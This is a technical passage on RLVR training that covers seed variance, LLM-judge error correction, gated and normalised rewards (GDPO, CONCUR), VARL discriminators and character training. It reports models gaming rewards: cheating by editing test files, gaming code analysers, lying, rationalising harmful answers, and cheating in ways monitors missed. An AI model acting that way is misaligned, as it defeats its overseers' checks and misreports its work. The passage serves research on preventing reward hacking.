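In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiment, RLVR reduced the share of answers without the requested final line from 24% to 2.5%. That share stayed flat in a control with random rewards, so the verifiable reward probably caused the improvement. The model still reasoned in Greek on about 98% of questions, although the reward didn't require it.

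The control has to start from the same checkpoint, because models respond differently to random rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B made large gains, while Llama and OLMo2 improved little or got worse. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), even two checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model produced different results after training on the same responses and random rewards.

A yoked control gives a twin model the rewards that the main model earned, in the same order, whatever the twin answers. It matches the amount and timing of reward, which random rewards may not. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses this design but notes that the control is limited because the two models come to give different answers, so they also differ in what they have practised.

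### How many runs and responses

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different results. Three of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's supervised fine-tuning runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same benchmark. The share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%, while the typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. A trainer therefore has to measure the variation between seeds separately for each attribute.

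If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds, detecting a difference $\Delta$ with 80% probability takes about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each kind. For a $\sigma$ of 5 points, *What Broke & Why* gives 16 runs for a 5-point difference, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. The three RLVR seeds in *MLToolBench* (2026) had a standard deviation of only about 1 point, which would reduce the last number to four. But three runs are too few to estimate $\sigma$ well. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's estimate of 4.4 points had a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

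Extra prompts can't replace extra runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, separates the sources of noise. With $m$ prompts and $k$ responses to each, the variance per run is

$$V = \sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}\times\text{prompt}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{sampling}}^2}{mk}$$

More prompts shrink the second and third terms, but only more training runs average out the first.

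Measuring rare behaviour also takes many responses. If a trainer finds no cases in $n$ independent responses, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about $3/n$. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found no Greek reasoning in 1,000 responses from an untrained model, so the upper limit on its rate is about 0.3%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with 80% probability takes about 2,300 accepted responses per checkpoint, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500. These figures assume independent responses. If a shortcut works on only a few prompts, sampling the other prompts more often won't reveal it.

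### Judges that change their errors

Nobody can read 23,500 responses closely, so trainers often use a language model as a judge. Suppose that 1% of accepted responses use a shortcut. A judge that catches 90% of shortcuts and clears 95% of the other responses flags 5.9% of the total, and most of these flags are false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction

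$$\hat\theta = \frac{f + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

where $f$ is the share flagged, $a$ the share of real cases that the judge catches and $b$ the share of other responses that it clears. The result here is 1%, as it should be.

The correction fails if training changes the judge's error rates. If the responses become harder to judge and $b$ falls to 90%, the judge flags 10.8% of them even though shortcuts are no more common. With the old error rates, the formula gives 6.8%, an apparent sevenfold increase in shortcuts.

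Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this problem with real models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. Measuring drift with a judge therefore means having people label a sample of answers from every checkpoint and reporting the judge's error rates for each.

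Length bias in judges is a particular problem because RLVR often makes responses longer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) has judges compare an answer with a padded version and a complete answer with a truncated one. Three judges favoured padding, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where 0 means no preference. They chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, so they could recognise quality but were also biased toward length. Claude had a slight bias against padding and chose the complete answer 96% of the time.

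Dividing a score by length doesn't necessarily remove the effect of length. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tried several measures of repetitive reasoning, and all of them mostly tracked length. They dropped any measure whose correlation with length was 0.6 or more, including one that had shown a 29-fold improvement. That rule could discard a real effect, since long reasoning may be harder to follow. It is usually better to compare responses to the same prompt that are similar in length.

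### Instruments that execute, count or judge

Many of the attributes have a part that a program can measure and a part that needs judgement:

| Attribute | Executed or counted | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about uncertainty | Calibration error against an answer key | Whether a closing message overstates the work |
| Legibility | How well a small model can continue the reasoning | How easily a person can follow it |
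| Side effects | Changed lines and differences in the final state | Whether the user would have accepted the change |
| Shortcuts | Invariance tests and extra hidden tests | Whether an unexpected behaviour is an error |
| Variety | PCMD, once a rule defines the modes | Whether two solutions are meaningfully different |

Programs give more repeatable results. Kadam cites a study in which the running time of the same code varied by 12% between runs, while the number of processor instructions varied by 0.03%. Judges are weaker on qualities such as readability. In another study that Kadam reviews, their scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. Judges also preferred longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones.

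A repeatable count can still measure the wrong thing. On the same generated code, one security analyser flagged 28% to 46% of programs and another flagged 9% to 17%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's first scoring program treated the last option mentioned anywhere in a response as the answer, so it often marked models wrong for discussing the alternatives. On one test, this error gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of almost 30 points. Mutation testing can expose such faults, and Kadam recommends having people review a sample to check the other instruments.

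## Adding a second signal without losing correctness

A trainer who can measure an unscored attribute can also reward it. Let $R$ be the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0, and let $S$ be a score between 0 and 1 for an attribute such as how small an edit is. The trainer can add the score to the verdict with a weight $\lambda$, or use a gated reward, in which the score counts only if the verifier accepts the response:

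$$r_{\text{added}} = R + \lambda S, \qquad r_{\text{gated}} = R\,(1 + \lambda S)$$

Each reward favours some accepted responses over others, whereas uniformity penalties and replay preserve variety whether or not the rarer answers are better.

### What a model can trade away

Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.1 and that a model can raise its score from 0 to 1 on every response by adopting a new style, but the new style passes less often. The switch increases the average reward as long as the new pass rate stays above these limits:

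| Pass rate before | Limit with the added reward | Limit with the gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 20% | 27.3% |
| 5% | None | 4.5% |

Gating limits the loss of correctness but doesn't rule it out. With the added reward, the model can earn more in total while losing up to 10 percentage points of its pass rate. On a problem it solves 5% of the time, it earns the most by giving up on correct answers and collecting the second reward on wrong ones. With the gated reward, the model can earn more while losing at most 9% of its passes, however hard the problem is.

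*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which an added reward went wrong. The model answered questions using a search tool, and its reward combined the overlap between its answer and the reference answer, credit for using the retrieved passages, and penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum response length did not prevent the run from later collapsing.

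To fix this, Verma multiplied the credit and penalties for search behaviour by a gate equal to the overlap $f$ times the logistic function of $f$. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when $f$ is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match. Verma reports that this stopped the model from raising its reward while getting worse at the task. The evidence comes from one person's small runs, but it agrees with the table above.

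Gating has drawbacks. If almost every attempt fails, the model learns almost nothing from the second reward. Gating also discards the score's information about failed attempts. When Zhan and colleagues multiplied the test verdict by edit precision, their smallest model passed 52.6% of tasks, compared with 55.3% for PreciseCoder, which also rewards failed attempts that fix some of the bugs. Gated penalties also should not exceed the reward for passing. Only accepted responses are penalized, so a larger penalty would give failed responses a higher total reward than accepted ones.

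A trainer shouldn't gate the calibration reward on correctness. If the reward counted stated confidence only when the answer was right, the model would do best to state 100% every time. RLCR avoids this by scoring the confidence of wrong answers too.

### How GRPO cancels the weight

A small $\lambda$ may not limit the second reward's influence, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the weight. Suppose the verifier accepts all four answers in a group and their second scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The rewards are $1+\lambda$, $1+\lambda$, 1 and 1. Their average is $1+\lambda/2$ and their standard deviation is $\lambda/2$. Ignoring the tiny constant in the denominator, the advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1 and −1 for any $\lambda$ above 0, whether it is 0.001 or 1.

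The weight works as intended in a mixed group. With $\lambda = 0.1$, two accepted answers with second scores of 1 and 0 earn 1.1 and 1.0, and two rejected answers earn 0. The advantages are about 1.09, 0.90, −1.00 and −1.00. The second score separates the two accepted answers by 0.19, compared with 2 in the group where every answer passed.

Gating doesn't help, because every response in an all-accepted group has passed the gate. The second reward alone determines the updates from these groups, so the problem grows as the model improves and such groups become more common.

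Capping the second reward doesn't help in these groups either. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 30 competition problems without an answer key. Responses that agreed with the group's most common answer earned 1 and the others −1. A bonus of at most 0.05 in either direction then ranked the responses that agreed. The cap prevents the bonus from lifting a disagreeing response above an agreeing one. But Gwak and Ritter note that the bonus weight approximately cancels when the whole group agrees.

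Leaving out the division restores the second score's weight, so it makes a difference of 0.1 between accepted answers in both example groups. But this can cause another problem if the rewards have different ranges. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With ordinary GRPO, the model used the right format 76% of the time on the test benchmark. Without the division, that figure was 0% on average over five runs, perhaps because the correctness reward's wider range outweighed the format reward.

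### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues propose group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO). It changes the order of the calculation:

1. Within each group, subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation separately for each reward.
2. Multiply each result by its weight and add them up.
3. Rescale the totals across the whole batch, which contains many groups.

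In the all-accepted group, the verdicts are identical and contribute nothing, while the second scores contribute $+\lambda$ or $-\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, answers with opposite signs differ by 0.20. In the mixed group, the two accepted answers differ by 0.23. The last step divides every group by the same number, so $\lambda$ gives the second reward a similar influence in both groups.

GDPO also preserves distinctions that GRPO loses. When one of two responses earns no reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1 whether the other response earns one or both of the two available rewards. GDPO's total advantages are −1 and +1 if the other response earns one reward, and −2 and +2 if it earns both.

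Normalisation and gating solve different problems, as another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on competition mathematics, with a second reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. The results on AIME 2024 were:

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, added length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
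| GDPO, added length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Writing short answers is easier than solving hard problems. In a similar run with a smaller model, the added length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Halving the length reward's weight hardly changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. With gating, lowering the weight made the model exceed the limit gradually more often, as a trainer would expect. The comparison has no run that rewarded correctness alone, so it doesn't show how much the length limit reduced accuracy.

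Verma tried a similar method on the search model, normalising the rewards for correctness, use of sources and search behaviour separately. None of four versions beat the gated reward with ordinary normalisation. Verma attributes this to the rewards rising and falling together, so that normalising them separately produces updates that partly cancel. The result is weak evidence against GDPO because one of the four runs crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

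### How large the weight can be

GDPO doesn't guarantee that a passing response gets a higher advantage than a failing one in the same group. PreciseCoder's reward, for example, combines the verdict with an $F_1$ score for precise repairs. A complete rewrite can pass with an $F_1$ near 0.1, while a failing attempt that cleanly fixes one of two bugs has an $F_1$ of 0.67. If $F_1$ has too much weight, the failing attempt can get the higher advantage.

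Zhan and colleagues give the verdict a weight of $1-\lambda$ and $F_1$ a weight of $\lambda$. They show that in a group of $G$ responses, a passing response always keeps the higher advantage if

$$\lambda < \frac{2}{2+\sqrt{2G}}$$

The limit follows from two extreme cases. After normalisation, the verdicts of a passing and a failing response differ by at least 2, and by exactly 2 when half the group passes. Their normalised $F_1$ scores differ by at most $\sqrt{2G}$, a gap reached when one score is as far above the average as the other is below it and all the others are exactly average. The passing response therefore stays ahead if $2(1-\lambda)$ is greater than $\lambda\sqrt{2G}$.

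Zhan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1/3 and use groups of six, for which the limit is about 0.37. The limit falls to exactly 1/3 for groups of eight and about 0.26 for groups of 16, so a trainer who uses larger groups may have to lower $\lambda$.

The bound only compares responses within the same group, so it doesn't limit how much an all-accepted group changes the model compared with a mixed group. Zhan and colleagues' statement that $\lambda$ has no effect when every response passes is true of GRPO, but by GDPO's formula $\lambda$ still scales the advantages in those groups.

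### Stopping the second reward from overturning the first

GDPO also ignores the size of differences in a score. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with groups of eight and equal weights for correctness and a gated second reward. In one group, all eight answers are right, and one has a second score 0.01 lower than the others, which gives it a total of about −2.47. In another, four answers are right, with full second scores, and four are wrong, each with a total of about −1.87. Training therefore pushes harder against the right answer with a trivial flaw than against the wrong answers.

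CONCUR adjusts the second scores before adding them to the main reward. It makes the smallest change, measured by squared distance, that satisfies two rules. If one response in a group has a higher main reward than another, its second score can't be lower, and all responses with a perfect main reward must have the same second score.

Suppose that the main reward is the share of tests passed, and the second reward favours short responses. The table shows one group of four, with equal weights for both rewards. Like Leng and colleagues' figures, it uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the one in the earlier examples:

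| Tests passed | Length score | Normalised length score | After CONCUR | GDPO total | CONCUR total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | +0.55 | −0.27 | −0.76 | −1.58 |
| 80% | 0.2 | −1.10 | −0.27 | −1.36 | −0.53 |
| 100% | 1.0 | +1.10 | +0.27 | +1.88 | +1.06 |
| 100% | 0.4 | −0.55 | +0.27 | +0.24 | +1.06 |

CONCUR first replaces the scores of the two perfect responses with their average. The response that passed 60% of its tests still has a higher length score than the one that passed 80%, so CONCUR averages those two as well. GDPO ranks the 60% response above the 80% response, while CONCUR ranks them correctly.

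When the verifier only accepts or rejects, this protection also prevents the second reward from distinguishing among accepted responses. They all have a perfect main reward, so CONCUR gives them all the same second score. In an all-accepted group, the second reward has no effect. In a mixed group, it only widens the gap between accepted and rejected responses. If the main reward were the three-test verdict on `median`, CONCUR would treat Fixes A to D alike even if the second reward measured honesty or legibility perfectly.

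Leng and colleagues trained three models on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. Every task had a gated length reward, and writing also had a gated score from a reward model. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average benchmark scores were:

| Method | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 41.3 | 62.3 |
| GDPO without the gated rewards | 49.2 | 57.0 |
| PAPO | 39.1 | 59.0 |
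| CONCUR | 48.8 | 68.6 |

CONCUR kept most of the gain in mathematics from dropping the gated rewards, and it also improved writing. Its average score over all 15 benchmarks was more than four points above GDPO's on each of the three models. The writing gains were smaller when a judge from another model family graded the responses. The accuracy gain in mathematics came with less control over length, since correct answers scored lower on length at the end of training than at the start.

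PAPO makes the opposite choice, normalising second rewards among passing responses only, so it ranks accepted answers. On every model, it had the lowest mathematics score of the seven existing methods compared. A trainer who wants to change accepted answers needs a method that ranks them, and these results show that ranking them can lower accuracy. But the results come from length rewards, which conflict with accuracy on hard mathematics. Ranking by an attribute that doesn't conflict with passing might lower accuracy much less.

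### Learning the second reward from examples

Some attributes are hard to turn into a formula but easy to show. *Right in the Right Way*, from July 2026, presents verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL), which learns the second reward from examples. It trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell example responses from the policy's responses. The policy's reward is

$$r = R \cdot D$$

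where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the response is one of the examples. A rejected response earns nothing, however closely it resembles an example. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, so it can learn to recognise the policy's new habits.

An ideal discriminator gives a response the score $D = \rho/(\rho+\pi)$, where $\rho$ is how common that kind of response is among the examples and $\pi$ is how common it is in the policy's output. Suppose that half of the policy's stories have an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human examples. If tone is the only difference, an ominous story gets 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, and any other story gets about 0.64. The score for ominous stories rises as they become rarer in the policy's output. VARL therefore helps keep common answers from crowding out others, but it moves the policy towards the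 mix found in the examples, which may not be even.

VARL uses $D$ as the reward instead of $\log D$. Because $\log D$ is negative, using it would make a correct answer earn less than a wrong one, which earns 0.

The experiments cover three tasks:

- **Bug fixing.** The examples were human repairs from 22,000 competitive-programming submissions. VARL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 50% to 65%, and its edits were about as small as the human ones. RLVR achieved similar accuracy but tended to rewrite the programs, although the prompt told it not to.
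- **Stories.** There is no answer key for stories, so a language model played the part of the verifier by comparing each story with a human one. According to a second, stronger judge, the share of comparisons that the model won rose from 2% to 22% with VARL. RLVR did slightly better, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of the human stories.
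- **A flawed verifier.** In the Countdown-Code puzzles, where a model can cheat by editing the test file, VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated about 1% of the time. Models that first imitated the examples and then went through RLVR cheated more than 96% of the time, with or without a KL penalty.

The KL penalty may have failed because it works token by token, whereas the discriminator scores the response as a whole. A response that cheats can share most of its text with an honest one and so receive only a small penalty.

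Multiplying the two rewards instead of adding them mattered only for the flawed verifier. Suppose the discriminator gives a cheating response 0.02 and any honest attempt 0.5. If the rewards are added, cheating earns 1.02 and an honest failure earns 0.5. If they are multiplied, cheating earns 0.02 and an honest failure earns zero. Cheating still earns more, and if the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation, a single cheating response among three honest failures has an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had earned the full reward. Multiplying therefore discourages cheating only if the model solves some of the puzzles honestly. For bug fixing, adding the rewards worked about as well because the discriminator already gave small edits higher scores.

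The product also lets a model give up more correctness for a higher $D$ than the gated reward with $\lambda = 0.1$ does. Halving the pass rate while doubling the average value of $D$ leaves the expected reward unchanged. VARL didn't lose correctness on bug fixing, where small edits and correct repairs are compatible.

The discriminator's input determines what the policy learns to match. When given full stories, the discriminator relied mostly on their length, and the length of the policy's stories fluctuated during training. Training became more stable when the input was limited to short descriptions of plot, style and tone. *Right in the Right Way* also warns that adversarial training is still prone to instability.

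### Training good character first

A developer can teach a model good behaviour before RLVR and hope that it lasts, instead of adding a second reward during RLVR. *It's Just a Small Weapon*, from November 2026, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. The researchers wrote a constitution with five rules for the model: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. The last two are easy to measure because the original model has neither preference.

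In this character training, the model trained first on synthetic documents about the rules, then on answers it had written with the constitution in view, and finally with rewards from a judge that checked whether its answers followed the constitution. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules. In one version, the model earned rewards for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. In the other, it worked on coding tasks where cheating could earn the reward.

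Some effects of character training survived further training. On short text tasks with exploitable grading, character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model after both were trained on the coding tasks. After training on the harmful requests, the character-trained models lied barely more often than before on an honesty test, while the original model's lying did increase. The preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted, but the preference for America often faded.

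Character training did not prevent the behaviour the new rewards favoured. After 60 steps, character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of the rewritten requests, compared with 82% for the original model. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. On impossible coding tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat.

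Continuing to reward models for following the constitution helped little. When the judge's reward replaced the helpfulness reward on some other prompts, character-trained models still gave harmful answers to 65% of the rewritten requests after 120 steps. Mixing questions about the constitution into the coding runs didn't reduce cheating, even though these questions took up about a quarter of each training step. The covariance rule suggests that this is because a reward for good answers to other questions leaves the rewards on the coding tasks unchanged, so cheating still earns more there. VARL instead applies its second reward to the response that might cheat.

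Character training also changed how the models justified themselves. The character-trained models preceded 92% of their harmful answers with reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. This reasoning could help a monitor notice the problem. But on one set of coding tasks, monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats, apparently because these models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot.

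The experiment used one model and deliberately extreme rewards. For example, every coding task in the cheating runs was open to cheating. Ordinary RLVR usually rewards neither honesty nor dishonesty, so character training may last longer there.

### Gaming the new score

A second reward gives the model something new to exploit. In a review of 628 studies of code quality, Kadam found that optimising a single automatic score encourages models to game it. Some models learned repairs that satisfied a code analyser but not human reviewers, and some reinforcement-learning policies produced trivial code. An empty function has no style problems, so an added reward for clean code can favour it. Gating that reward, so that only code that passes the tests receives it, prevents this as long as the tests reject empty functions.

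Gating doesn't prevent gaming among accepted responses, however. Fix D could earn the full bonus for clean code, since recognising two test inputs needs only a few tidy lines. Kadam also trained two Gemma 4 models with GRPO, rewarding code that passed its tests and had no analyser warnings. The table shows results for the 31-billion-parameter model. "Best of four" means choosing among four samples with the help of the public tests and the analyser:

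| Method | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Judge's rating, out of 5 | HumanEval+ pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 26.5 | 3.74 | 96.1% |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 4.48 | 94.0% |
| GRPO, then best of four | 12.9 | 4.51 | 88.3% |

Training removed a third of the issues that remained after choosing the best of four, but the judge's assessments showed almost no improvement. The pass rate fell, though training may not lower it in general, because the smaller Gemma model's rate rose and the larger model did about equally well on newer contest problems with and without training. Still, fewer warnings alone wouldn't show that the code had become easier to maintain.

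A second reward can improve accuracy without selecting better reasoning. Gwak and Ritter compared a bonus for confident responses with one based on how the model's uncertainty varied over the response. Among correct responses, a judge preferred the reasoning in those selected using the confidence score to the reasoning in randomly chosen ones. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the judge rated the reasoning in correct responses selected using the uncertainty score worse than in random ones. Yet both bonuses raised that model's average accuracy by about two points, so higher accuracy is not evidence that the second reward improved the attribute it was meant to improve.

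### Faulty examples and the price in accuracy

A reward learned from examples can reproduce their faults. The examples for VARL's flawed-verifier task came from o4-mini rather than people, and 10% of them cheated. By the formula for an ideal discriminator, if a policy cheats 1% of the time, a cheating response gets a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.91, while an honest solution gets about 0.48. Training should then make cheating more common until it reaches 10%. In the experiment, cheating became more common around step 30 but soon fell back to near zero. The real discriminator was therefore more useful than an ideal one, but nothing in the method guarantees this. Likewise, if human programmers often leave edge cases untested without saying so, a model that matches them will too.

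When an attribute makes passing less likely, no normalisation method can remove the conflict. When Liu and colleagues added a length reward and trained with GDPO, the share of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's AIME responses over the length limit fell from 71.3% to 0.1%, but accuracy fell from 63.7% to 56.9%. RLCR lowered accuracy by up to three points in some comparisons. The trainer can sometimes avoid the conflict by using a separate model for the attribute, such as a translator for legibility, and training the solver on correctness alone. Otherwise the trainer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for the attribute. With a gated reward, a perfect second score can offset the loss of up to one in eleven correct answers at $\lambda = 0.1$, and up to half of them at $\lambda = 1$.
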